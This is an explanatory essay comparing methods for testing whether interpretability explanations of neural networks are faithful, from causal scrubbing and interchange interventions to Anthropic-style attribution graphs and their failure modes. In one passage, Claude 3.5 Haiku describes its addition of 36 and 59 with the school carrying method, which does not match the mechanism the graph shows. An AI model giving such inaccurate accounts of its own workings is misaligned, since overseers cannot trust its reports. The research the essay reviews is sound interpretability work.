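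With the first two parts, 88% of the performance remained, compared with 84% for the first and third and 72% for all three. The score falls as the hypothesis becomes more detailed because each added detail permits more swaps. The full version combined values from up to 51 different inputs in one run. Redwood Research concluded that the hypothesis was reasonably accurate but subtly wrong in several places.

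A second application shows how the method can improve a hypothesis. Induction heads continue repeated text. If "A B" occurred earlier and the text has reached "A" again, they raise the logit of "B". In the textbook account, such a head compares the current token with the token just before each earlier position. This account preserved only 35% of the performance in a two-layer model. A revised hypothesis preserved 86%. It allowed the head to match three consecutive tokens instead of one, let more information from the first layer reach the head, and separately described three first-layer heads that attend to repetitions of the current token.

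Such scores are hard to interpret, and in a comment a few months later, one co-author admitted having been wrong to claim to know how. A score of 95% would have suggested that an explanation was basically correct, but a middling score might mean that it was mostly right or too incomplete to be useful. Buck Shlegeris, another co-author, later wrote that these disappointing results led the team to give up interpretability research. He doubts that anyone has produced a very faithful explanation of a non-toy model, and thinks researchers should judge their methods by how well they work on practical tasks. Another commenter pointed out that explanations of some toy models, such as networks that do modular arithmetic, have held up well under similar tests.

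Another objection is that the test is too strict, since a hypothesis might deserve to count as a real finding even if the model performs much worse under so many simultaneous swaps. This seems right for a rough description, but not for a hypothesis offered as the whole mechanism. If the components computed only what the hypothesis attributes to them, the swaps would not have reduced performance.

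### Interchange interventions

The other method makes swaps that should change the output, and checks that it changes in the right way. It is based on the theory of causal abstraction, which *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) presents as a foundation for finding algorithms that are "faithful simplifications" of a network. An algorithm abstracts a network if interventions on its variables and the corresponding interventions on the network have matching effects.

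Suppose a network adds three numbers, $x$, $y$ and $z$, and a researcher believes it computes $S = x + y$ first and then adds $z$. The researcher also has to say where in the network $S$ is. The test uses two inputs, a base (1, 2, 3) and a source (4, 5, 6).

1. Run the algorithm on the source. The intermediate sum $S$ is 9.
2. Run it on the base, but set $S$ to 9. The output is 9 + 3 = 12, where the base alone would give 6.
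3. Run the network on the base, patch in the source's activations at the place that supposedly holds $S$, and see whether the output is 12.

An output of 12 gives the hypothesis only limited support, because each source number in this pair is 3 higher than the corresponding base number, so swapping the sum of any two numbers raises the output by 6. The table shows what the network would output depending on what the place in question contains, with this source and with a better one.

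| What the place holds | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (4, 7, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| $x + y$ | 12 | 14 |
| $y + z$ | 12 | 17 |
| $x + z$ | 12 | 15 |
| $x$ only | 9 | 9 |
| $x + y + z$ | 15 | 20 |

Researchers therefore test many pairs and measure interchange accuracy (in full, interchange intervention accuracy), the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) applies this measure to language models and takes a high value to mean that the model faithfully implements the hypothesis.

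Causal scrubbing can also distinguish orders of addition. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* tested it on a hand-built graph that adds four digits in a fixed order, using 24 hypotheses that each proposed a different order. The correct hypothesis had an error of 0, compared with 68.2 for random labels. Swapping the two digits that the graph adds first made no difference, as expected. Other changes raised the error, with larger increases when more of the computation was wrong.

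#### Finding the place

In early work with interchange interventions, researchers had to guess where each variable was in the network. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* calls this a clear limitation, since someone who guesses wrong may miss structure that exists. A network may also spread $S$ over many neurons.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns the place instead. It looks for a rotation $R$ of the activations after which the variable occupies a few coordinates of its own. To make a swap, it rotates the base and source activations, replaces those coordinates and rotates back:

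$$h' = R^{-1}\big(P_0 R\,h_{\text{base}} + P_1 R\,h_{\text{source}}\big)$$

Here $P_1$ keeps the coordinates assigned to the variable and $P_0$ keeps the others. Gradient descent adjusts $R$ so that the network's outputs after swaps match the algorithm's as often as possible. The researcher no longer has to guess, but the search now optimises the same match rate that is supposed to be the evidence.

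### False hypotheses whose errors cancel

The result of causal scrubbing is an average, which a false hypothesis can leave unchanged. In one example from *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, the task is to add up a list of numbers, the last of which is always −1 or +1. The model computes the correct sum and then adds 2, so its error is always 2. The false hypothesis is that the model ignores the last number.

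Under this hypothesis, scrubbing may replace the last number with one from another list. In half the cases the replacement is the same number, and the error stays at 2. In a quarter, −1 replaces +1, which cancels the mistake and reduces the error to 0. In the remaining quarter, +1 replaces −1 and the error grows to 4. The average error is still 2, compared with 6 for random labels, so the false hypothesis recovers 100% of the performance.

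The post's second example, in which the model does no better than random labels, is less convincing because there is no performance to recover. But both examples suggest that errors can cancel only if some swaps improve the model's answers, and swaps can do little to improve a model that is nearly always right. The parenthesis checker had a loss of 0.0003, so cancellation is unlikely to explain its scores.

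The simplest remedy is to compare losses on individual examples, where errors of 0 and 4 are clearly different from 2. The post recommends this, and researchers at Redwood told its authors that they had started doing it. Redwood Research had also proposed letting an adversary add detail to a hypothesis wherever the addition changes the result most, to expose what the hypothesis left out. In the example above, though, the obvious addition is that the last number matters, and adding it leaves the average at 2, so an adversary that compares only averages could also miss the problem.

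Some false hypotheses pass even when nothing cancels. If two features always occur together in the data, scrubbing can't distinguish a detector of one from a detector of the other. It also can't distinguish two algorithms if the hypothesis specifies only the result they share. For example, a hypothesis that some part of a model sorts a list is correct whichever sorting method the model uses. Redwood Research answers that passing is provisional, like other empirical support, and that a later, more specific hypothesis can overturn it. That's reasonable, but it means a score is informative only alongside the hypothesis and data used to compute it.

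### Waking a dormant pathway

Makelov, Lange and colleagues showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) that swapping the values of a few learned coordinates can produce exactly the predicted output through a pathway the network otherwise never uses.

In their example, a network copies its input $x$ to the output through three hidden units. Unit 1 holds $x$, but the output doesn't use it. Unit 2 is always 0, though the output would add twice its value if it were nonzero. Unit 3 also holds $x$, and it alone passes $x$ to the output. With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, we can swap different parts of the hidden state.

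| What the researcher swaps | Hidden units afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| unit 3 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| units 1 and 2 completely | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| only the shared direction of units 1 and 2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The last row shows the illusion. Swapping along the direction in which units 1 and 2 increase together adds 2 to each. The difference between the inputs comes from unit 1, which doesn't affect the output, but the swap puts half of that difference into unit 2, which affects the output strongly. The output is 5, as if the researcher had found where the network stores $x$. A method that searches for directions with the right effect can find this one as easily as the true one.

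Makelov and colleagues suggest two checks. The first is to remove the part of the direction that has no effect on the output (here, unit 1) and swap only what remains. Unit 2 is 0 for both inputs, so this swap does nothing, which exposes the illusion. The second is to compare how much the two parts vary across ordinary inputs, since a dormant part hardly varies. Checking whether the altered state is unusually far from the original wouldn't help much because, as *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out, the edit along a single direction is never larger than the full difference between the two states.

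The problem also occurs in a real model. On the indirect object task, Makelov and colleagues patched a direction in an MLP layer and reduced the logit difference by 46.7%. Patching the entire layer, which contains that direction, increased the difference by only 8%.

Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, including Geiger, who co-wrote the original paper, published a reply in 2024. According to *Whose Effect Is It?*, they argue that such effects can still be meaningful. This argument has some merit, because the intervention does change the output and so reveals what the network would do in that state. A developer who wants to control the model may need nothing more. Comparing a direction's effect with that of the whole layer isn't a decisive test either. *Whose Effect Is It?* notes that the direction that Makelov and colleagues regard as genuine also has a larger effect than patching everything at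 its location.

The reply is less persuasive when we ask how the model reached an output. In the example, unit 2 contributed nothing on either input, so an explanation that places $x$ in units 1 and 2 is false for every ordinary run, even though it perfectly predicts the result of this intervention.

### Can any algorithm be made to fit?

DAS allows only rotations, which are linear. The definition of causal abstraction has no such restriction, and a network might encode a variable nonlinearly. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if researchers allow any reversible map between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables, then, under fairly mild assumptions, every algorithm for a task fits every network that solves the task.

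The proof mainly assumes that the activations at each layer still determine the exact input. A sufficiently complicated map can then recover the input, compute what the algorithm would output after the swap, and choose activations that make the network produce that output. The map therefore does the computation that the network is hypothesized to do. The proof also assumes that each possible output can be produced by some activations at every layer, and that the network is large enough to match the algorithm's steps. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that some of these assumptions can fail.

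Their experiments are more worrying than the proof, because they used maps that researchers can train. One hypothesis for the indirect object task has a single intermediate variable, which records whether the giver's name was the first or second of the two names. They tested it on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. With a non-linear map, interchange accuracy reached 100% in models with random weights, which can't do the task. In the largest model, which began to learn the task around training step 3,000, the most powerful map had nearly perfect accuracy at every step they tested, including before training.

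In a small network that compares pairs of items, one false-looking hypothesis stayed at around 50% with every map, apparently because even the non-linear map was too weak to use the information. More importantly, when Sutter and colleagues trained a map for the indirect object task on some names and tested it on others, accuracy was low. The map had fitted something specific to the training names, not a variable that the model uses for all names. Testing on new names is therefore a useful safeguard, though the paper gives no rule for how different the test inputs must be.

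#### Are linear maps safe?

An obvious answer is to allow only linear maps, and the experiments partly support it. In the 410-million-parameter model, linear maps became more accurate roughly as the model learned the task. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, knew of no pretrained large language model that had been shown to encode a causal variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks do. Sutter and colleagues consider the evidence for non-linear encoding stronger than that. They recommend linear maps where there is reason to expect linear encoding, and otherwise see no principled way to balance a map's accuracy against its complexity. They also found that linear maps sometimes did better than the model itself, so even linear maps may partly learn the task.

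*Parasite Features* (2026) makes the linear answer look weaker. It shows that linear maps can also find spurious variables, by linking causally unconnected features that together imitate the variable in the hypothesis. More flexible maps increase the risk. In one of the paper's cases, a map made the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural. The paper still recommends more flexible maps when simple ones fail, since the real variable may exist in a form that a simple map can't find. It also recommends harder tasks.

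According to *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026), a high interchange accuracy doesn't establish where in the network each of the algorithm's variables is, even if the network and the algorithm agree perfectly under interventions. Locating the variables requires a constructive abstraction, which divides the network's variables into separate blocks and assigns one block to each variable of the algorithm. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) adds that several maps may connect the same network to the same algorithm, so finding one that works doesn't rule out others.

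High interchange accuracy is weak evidence on its own. It is much stronger evidence if the researcher chose the type of map beforehand, if the same procedure fails on a network with random weights, and if the map works on inputs unlike those used to train it. Sutter and colleagues' map for the indirect object task would have failed the last two tests.

### A parallel mechanism that the hypothesis omits

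On the fourth view, omitting a parallel mechanism counts against a hypothesis if that mechanism interferes with the predicted effect of a swap. In the four-component model, ignoring C and D, the output is $4\cdot\max(A,B)$. Suppose A and B both detect whether a name occurs twice, as happens in half the prompts, but the hypothesis mentions only A.

Causal scrubbing then treats B as unimportant and gives it the value from a random prompt. If a name occurs twice, A is on and the output is 4 regardless of B. If no name does, A is off, but B is on half the time, which makes the output 4 instead of 0. The output is therefore wrong in a quarter of all runs. Interchange interventions also fail in a quarter of cases, though not the same ones, so interchange accuracy is 75%. They fail when the base prompt repeats a name and the source doesn't, because switching A off should reduce the output to 0,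 but B keeps it at 4. If the hypothesis places the variable in A and B together, a swap changes both and accuracy rises to 100%.

A backup that takes over when A is off would give the same 75%, because the swap activates the backup. So this view can detect both kinds of omission that motivated the second view, but the prompts must differ in the right way, so a single prompt isn't enough to test an interpretation of this kind. If every prompt repeats a name, each swap replaces "on" with "on", and the hypothesis that mentions only A passes both tests.

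The hypothesis that passes with A and B together may still be vague. It can correctly treat them as one block that detects repetition but leave out that the block contains two detectors, either of which is enough on its own.

Suppression is harder to catch. Redwood Research warns that causal scrubbing, like the faithfulness score, can give a higher score to a hypothesis that ignores components opposing the right answer. It can also fail to detect that a hypothesis has left out C and D. By default, causal scrubbing gives all the unimportant inputs of a component values from the same random prompt. If D is on whenever C is, the two still cancel after every swap, so leaving both out doesn't lower the hypothesis's score.

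## Fifth view: the path is traced in a simplified copy of the model

Causal scrubbing and interchange interventions test an algorithm that a researcher has already thought of. Thinking of the right one can be harder than testing it, especially when the parts are heads and neurons that each do several unrelated jobs. On the fifth view, researchers should build a copy of the model from parts that people can understand, trace how those parts influenced each other on one prompt, and then check the path in the original model. The path is faithful if interventions on the original have the effects predicted from the copy.

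Two papers from Anthropic made this approach prominent. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model released in 2024. Most of the slices discussed so far came from much smaller models.

The case for the approach is largely practical. Lindsey and colleagues expect mechanisms to become harder to guess as models become more capable, so researchers need tools that can reveal mechanisms they didn't expect. One surprise came from a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Haiku wrote any of the second line. Suppressing the "rabbit" features made Haiku write a different line that ended in "habit". Few people would have thought to test for this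 at the line break.

Lindsey and colleagues also report that the method gave them satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples come from that quarter.

### From transcoder to graph

*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) traced paths between transcoder features by extending them one step at a time and keeping the strongest. Ameisen and colleagues build on this idea.

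1. **Train a cross-layer transcoder** on the model's MLP layers, with a penalty that keeps most features inactive at any time. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the imitated output of that layer and all later ones.
2. **Build the replacement model.** The transcoder's imitation takes the place of every MLP layer, while the attention layers stay as they were.
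3. **Fit it to one prompt.** The researchers run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns and the scaling factors from layer normalisation. They hold these fixed in the copy. At each MLP layer they also add an error term, equal to whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. They call the result a local replacement model.
4. **Draw the attribution graph.** Its nodes are the active features, the prompt's tokens, the error terms and the likeliest output tokens. Its edges show how much each node contributed directly to each later one.
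5. **Prune the graph**, keeping the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output.
6. **Group similar features by hand** into labelled blocks, which Ameisen and colleagues call supernodes. For example, three features that respond to the word "digital" in different contexts can form one block.
7. **Intervene on the original model.** The researchers suppress or activate a block and check whether other features and the output change as the graph predicts.

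In symbols, the transcoder in the first step computes

$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\big(W^{\ell}_{\text{enc}}\,x^{\ell}\big), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W^{\ell'\to\ell}_{\text{dec}}\,a^{\ell'}$$

where $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $a^{\ell}$ holds the feature activations, and $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ is the imitation of that layer's MLP output. JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. Training reduces the gap between $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ and the real output, with a penalty for active features. The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active per token, and its normalised reconstruction error is 21.7%.

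These errors add up when the replacement model runs without correction. Ameisen and colleagues tested this on an 18-layer research model, using prompts that the model completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The replacement model's top prediction matched the original's on only half of these prompts.

The local replacement model, by contrast, always matches the original output exactly because its error terms guarantee it, so the match is not evidence that the features are right. Even if the transcoder had no active features, the error terms would supply everything and the outputs would still match.

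Fixing the attention patterns and scaling factors makes the direct effects between features linear. The weight of the edge from node $s$ to node $t$ is

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ and $w_{s\to t}$ is the strength of the connection on this prompt. The weights of all edges into a feature add up to its total input, before the threshold. Researchers can therefore say how much of a feature's activation came from each source, without ablating anything.

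Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To prune them, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute values of the edge weights and rescale them so that the edges into each node sum to 1. With $N$ as the matrix of rescaled weights, the influence of each node on each later one is

$$B = N + N^2 + N^3 + \cdots = (I-N)^{-1} - I$$

The first term covers direct edges, the second covers paths with two edges, and so on. Researchers then keep the most influential nodes until they account for about 80% of the influence on the output. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of 10 and, together with edge pruning, the number of edges by a factor of 500. Because the calculation uses absolute values, two large contributions that cancel each other can both stay in the graph. Including such a pair does not raise a slice's faithfulness score.

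### Graph completeness and replacement scores

Error nodes have no incoming edges, so a path traced backwards stops when it reaches one. Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a graph this affects.

Graph completeness is the share of the nodes' input that comes from features or tokens rather than error nodes, weighted by each node's influence on the output. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that can be traced back through features to the tokens.

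Suppose a token activates feature 1, which activates feature 2, which raises the output. If feature 1, feature 2 and the output each get 80% of their input from the previous node and 20% from an error node, graph completeness is 80%. But the replacement score is only $0.8^3$, or 51%, because the losses multiply along the path. With six links, completeness would still be 80%, but the replacement score would be 26%.

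Ameisen and colleagues compared a cross-layer transcoder with a set of per-layer transcoders, whose features each write to a single layer. Both had 10 million features in total. The comparison used the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone".

| Type | Graph completeness | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

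Per-layer and cross-layer transcoders are nearly equal on completeness, but per-layer transcoders have a much lower replacement score, probably because their paths are longer. On an analogy prompt ("Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:"), the average path had 3.7 steps with per-layer transcoders and 2.3 with the cross-layer transcoder.

Other researchers have since reported higher scores. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) report a completeness of about 0.95 and a replacement score of about 0.8 for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B in *CLT-Forge*, which presents an open-source library for training these transcoders. But scores from different papers aren't always comparable. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) counts only features that its method has placed in groups, so an ungrouped feature lowers the score much as an error node would. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery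 and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) found that both scores rose with conversation length, and leaves the explanation to future work.

Pruning also lowers the scores, because the deleted nodes count as errors. The table shows this for the prompt "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the model completes with "SG".

| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Graph completeness |
|---|---|---|
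| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Graph completeness is mostly unrelated to completeness as Wang and colleagues define it, which requires the slice and the model to agree after the same parts are removed from both. Computing graph completeness doesn't involve removing anything. A dormant backup has no influence on the output in an ordinary run, so a graph can omit it and still score 100%. More importantly, both graph scores measure how much of the copy's computation runs through features, not whether the original model computes the output in the same way.

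### Adding 36 and 59

Haiku's graph for "calc: 36+59=", the clearest example of what the method can find, shows separate paths for the answer's last digit and its approximate size.

On the last-digit path, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for adding two such numbers. That feature activates others for sums ending in 5. On the other path, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92. Together the two paths favour 95, which is close to 92 and ends in 5. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1, which doesn't match the graph.

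The features for particular pairs of endings act like entries in an addition table. Ameisen and colleagues explain that the copy needs them because a feature responds when a weighted sum of its inputs passes a threshold. Suppose a single feature responded to every pair that adds up to 5. Its weighted sums for 1+4 and 2+3 would together equal those for 1+3 and 2+4, because both sets contain the same numbers in the same positions. Then the feature would also respond to at least one of 1+3 and 2+4, which don't add up to 5. So the copy needs an intermediate step between reading the two numbers and representing their sum.

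To check the graph, the researchers set each block of features to the negative of its usual value. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 weakened the whole last-digit path but left the features for sums near 92 mostly intact. The model then answered 98, as if both numbers ended in 9. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, not the 92 that the same reasoning predicts, so Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into the exact numbers. Suppressing the features for approximate size did not affect the last-digit path. The results support two largely separate paths, although the graph doesn't predict every answer.

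Lindsey and colleagues found parallel paths on almost every prompt they investigated. For "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph shows a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin and a direct connection from Dallas to Austin. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento", so the two-step path matters, but the direct connection remains part of the explanation.

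An attribution graph can show parallel paths because its edges measure contributions in the ordinary run, whether or not the output would have been the same without one of those paths. Ameisen and colleagues consider necessity too strict a criterion when several mechanisms cooperate. In the terms of the second view, a graph can include both mechanisms that contributed and mechanisms that were active but redundant, though it usually omits dormant ones.

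### What the interventions test

Step 7 matters a great deal because the graph describes the copy. Ameisen and colleagues use "mechanistic faithfulness" to mean how similarly the copy and the original respond to the same changes.

Some of the agreement is automatic. If the graph has a direct edge from feature X to feature Y, suppressing X will almost always weaken Y, because the researchers also hold the attention patterns fixed during the intervention. Testing whether the effect continues from Y to Z and then to the output is more informative. Lindsey and colleagues rely most on changes in the model's actual output, which the method doesn't guarantee.

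Ameisen and colleagues also tested the graphs more broadly by ablating every feature across 20 prompts and comparing the results with the graphs' predictions. The rank correlation between a feature's predicted influence on a later feature and its measured effect was 0.72. They then made the same changes in the local replacement model and the original. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical), but the agreement fell substantially over further layers. This is a problem for long paths because their later steps aren't confirmed automatically.

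The individual case studies are also less strict tests than they may appear. Researchers usually suppress a whole block of features, often more strongly than switching it off, and choose the range of layers that gives the largest effect. Such tests can confirm that the "Texas" features matter for the answer "Austin", but a graph with hundreds of nodes implies many finer predictions that nobody has checked.

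### What the graph leaves out

Frozen attention patterns cause some of the most serious omissions. The graph shows what information moved from one word to another, but not why the model moved it. Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". The graph traces the answer back to the earlier "Sally". It doesn't show that a head attended there because the word before it was also "Aunt", which is the whole mechanism of an induction head.

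The indirect object circuit would have the same problem. Its S-inhibition heads work by changing where the name mover heads attend. With those attention patterns fixed, the graph could show "John" being copied to the output, but not what led the model to copy "John" rather than "Mary". The interventions wouldn't reveal the missing step either, because they hold the same patterns fixed.

By default, graphs also omit inactive features, even when their inactivity explains the output. Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active unless features for familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model made up an answer, researchers may need to know what switched off the "can't answer" features, but the graph omits them. Ameisen and colleagues found them by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin". In the four-component model, a graph would likewise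 omit C if D kept it inactive, and D would then appear to do nothing.

Error nodes can hide even more. Haiku refused a request for malware disguised with scrambled capitals and spelling, but researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from because nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. Limits on computing power can exclude further parts before pruning begins. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), for instance, considers only the 7,500 most influential features.

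The final diagram is smaller still because researchers pick out the blocks they find interesting and often drop routine but necessary ones, such as features that indicate a maths problem. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately don't measure whether the remaining parts are sufficient for the output. Such a diagram might fail the first view's test even if every arrow in it is correct. As with the small slices in Bushnaq and colleagues' study, the deleted parts may have been suppressing others.

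An attribution graph also can't compute an output, unlike a slice that researchers run with everything else ablated. It records how much each node contributed on one prompt. Changing a word in the prompt can change the attention patterns, error terms and active features, and the old edge weights don't determine the new ones. The local replacement model can run after an intervention, but it still uses attention patterns and error terms from the original prompt. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their graphs are only locally valid, and that the field's larger goal is a set of readable parts and connections that holds for every input.

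### A memorised list

Omissions are easier to allow for than a path that the original model doesn't contain. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) shows how training a transcoder can create such a path. When researchers use learned features only to describe a model's activations, any readable description that fits is valid. But a transcoder imitates a computation, and it can match the original's results on the training data by computing them differently.

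Olah's example is a layer that receives a list of numbers and outputs the absolute value of each. It can do so with two units per number:

$$y_i = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. A transcoder trained on random lists learns almost exactly these units as its features. Olah then made one list, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \ldots)$, appear in 5% of the training examples. The transcoder now learned an additional feature that detects $p$ and outputs $p$:

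$$p\cdot\text{ReLU}(\lambda\,p\cdot x - b)$$

For example, with $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$, this feature outputs $p$ when the input is $p$, but outputs zero when only one or two of the input's first three numbers are 1 and the rest are 0.

The original layer handles each number separately, with no special treatment for $p$. Memorising $p$ lowers the transcoder's penalty for active features, because one feature is active instead of three. In Olah's experiments, memorised features appeared only when the data contained repetition and the penalty was strong enough. Someone who traced a path through this feature would wrongly conclude that the original model had memorised the list.

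The difference is visible in the Jacobian, the table of rates at which each output changes with each input. For the first three numbers, at the input $p$, the original layer and the memorised feature (again with $\lambda = 1$) have

$$J_{\text{layer}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{memorised}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

In the layer, each output depends only on its own input. In the memorised feature, each output depends on all three inputs. Olah therefore proposes Jacobian matching, which adds a penalty for the difference between the two tables:

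$$\lVert J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{transcoder}}\rVert_F^2$$

Calculating both tables in full would take a lot of compute, but comparing their effects on random directions gives the same result on average. In the example, this penalty removed the memorised feature, although the features for the three affected numbers remained slightly distorted.

Jacobian matching may be harder to apply to a language model. A transcoder can partly satisfy the penalty with features that have large weights but are barely active, which improves the Jacobian match without capturing the mechanism. A perfect match may also be undesirable, because each neuron in a real model helps represent several concepts, and the true Jacobian therefore includes side effects that a clean description should leave out. Olah calls the work very preliminary, and the example has only one layer.

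### Two steps rewritten as one

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 study, found another kind of error in a network whose mechanism the researchers had written by hand. The network computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is 1 for true or −1 for false. The result should be true only if a differs from b and c differs from d. The first layer detects the differences:

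$$e = \text{ReLU}(a-b-1),\quad f = \text{ReLU}(b-a-1),\quad g = \text{ReLU}(c-d-1),\quad h = \text{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

The second layer combines them into the answer:

$$i = \text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

| Inputs (a, b, c, d) | First layer (e, f, g, h) | Answer i |
|---|---|---|
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 1 |
| (1, −1, 1, 1) | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 |

The researchers trained both types of transcoder on all 16 possible inputs, and both reproduced the network perfectly. The per-layer transcoder also recovered the two steps, since its second-layer feature read e, f, g and h. The cross-layer transcoder used no second-layer features. Its first-layer features detected combinations of the original inputs and wrote the final answer directly.

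A graph based on this cross-layer transcoder would show the answer coming directly from the inputs, but the real network can't produce the answer when the connection between its layers is cut. The graph would still score 100% on both completeness and replacement, because the transcoder's reconstruction is perfect and the error nodes are therefore zero.

The sparsity penalty encourages the shortcut because it depends on the length of a feature's combined output to all layers, which grows more slowly than the number of layers. A feature that writes with strength 1 to four layers has a combined length of $\sqrt{4} = 2$, whereas four separate features with strength 1 have a total length of 4. An early feature that is already active therefore adds less to the penalty by writing to later layers than new features would by becoming active there.

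Ameisen and colleagues had already recognised this risk. For the Copenhagen analogy, their per-layer graph contained a path of seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version collapsed into features in the first layer. If those seven features only pass on the same information, the shorter graph is easier to read and loses little. But the researchers also saw Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other across layers, and the cross-layer graph doesn't show that interaction.

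#### Evidence from GPT-2 and Gemma

The 2026 study then looked for signs of the same shortcut in language models. In GPT-2 small, the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. Per-layer transcoders trained on the same data had about the same number in every layer, so the imbalance doesn't come from GPT-2's activations alone.

The researchers built graphs for Gemma-2-2B on several dozen prompts. The direct contributions to the output came fairly evenly from all layers with per-layer transcoders, but nearly all came from the first two layers with a cross-layer transcoder. This comparison is weaker, because the two sets of transcoders came from different projects and may differ in other ways.

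In the study's most detailed example, Gemma predicts "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" in the MIT software licence. The per-layer graph has one group of features for words related to selling and another for lists of present-tense verbs, which together favour "sell". The cross-layer graph looks more like pure memorisation, with connections mainly from features for individual tokens. The researchers found nothing in it that corresponded to the verb-list features.

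Those features were active on 11 of 20 new prompts with lists of present-tense verbs and on none of 20 controls. Suppressing them changed Gemma's prediction from "sell" to "selling", and had a similar effect in the text of a licence that the researchers had invented. So the cross-layer graph probably omits something that the model uses. This doesn't show that the rest of the per-layer graph is right, and the researchers concede that it might contain intermediate steps that Gemma doesn't have.

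#### Does a wrong path matter if its predictions are right?

In an online discussion of the study, one commenter argued that an unfaithful path matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new kinds of input. They suggested that the toy network would be more convincing if the researchers gave it inputs other than 1 and −1 and showed that the copy failed. Another commenter asked whether the path matters at all, given that a single layer can do this task.

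The researchers liked the proposed test but didn't accept it as a definition. Two systems might multiply any two numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the school method. Testing them on new inputs would never distinguish them, yet an explanation that confused the two methods would be wrong. The researchers added that a transcoder is meant to show how the original model solved the task, not just to reproduce its results.

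The toy network supports their reply, though a little algebra is needed to see it. The answer i can also come from a single layer with four units:

$$\text{ReLU}\big(\pm(a-b)\pm(c-d)-3\big)$$

one for each choice of signs. The sum of these units equals the network's answer on the 16 training inputs, and also on every other input with values between −1 and 1. Testing fractions in that range would reveal nothing. The two come apart on some inputs outside it, such as (2, −1, 1, 1), where the network outputs 1 and the single layer outputs 0.

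The one-step explanation also gives wrong predictions when someone edits the network. If a developer sets e, f, g and h to zero, the network's output is always 0, but the one-step explanation predicts no change. (The trained transcoder used eight features, not these four units, so it may behave differently on new inputs.) The commenter's standard is reasonable for someone who only wants to predict outputs, but too weak for someone who plans to change the model or wants to know which intermediate steps it used.

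### Proposed remedies

The simplest remedy for skipped steps is to use per-layer transcoders, whose features can't write to later layers. But their paths are longer and their replacement scores are lower, and they can still memorise data, since Olah's example used a transcoder for a single layer. They also weren't clearly more faithful than cross-layer transcoders in Ameisen and colleagues' tests, where both kinds predicted the directions of changes after an intervention about equally well.

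The 2026 study suggests keeping cross-layer transcoders but penalising a feature's output to each layer separately, or allowing the feature to write only to the next few layers. The researchers hadn't tested either change. Another commenter had tried the separate penalties on Qwen 3 models and saw little difference in how active features were spread across layers. To check an existing graph, the researchers recommend breaking the connection between two layers in the original model. The behaviour should survive if the later layer only adds to the same feature, but fail if that layer uses an intermediate result.

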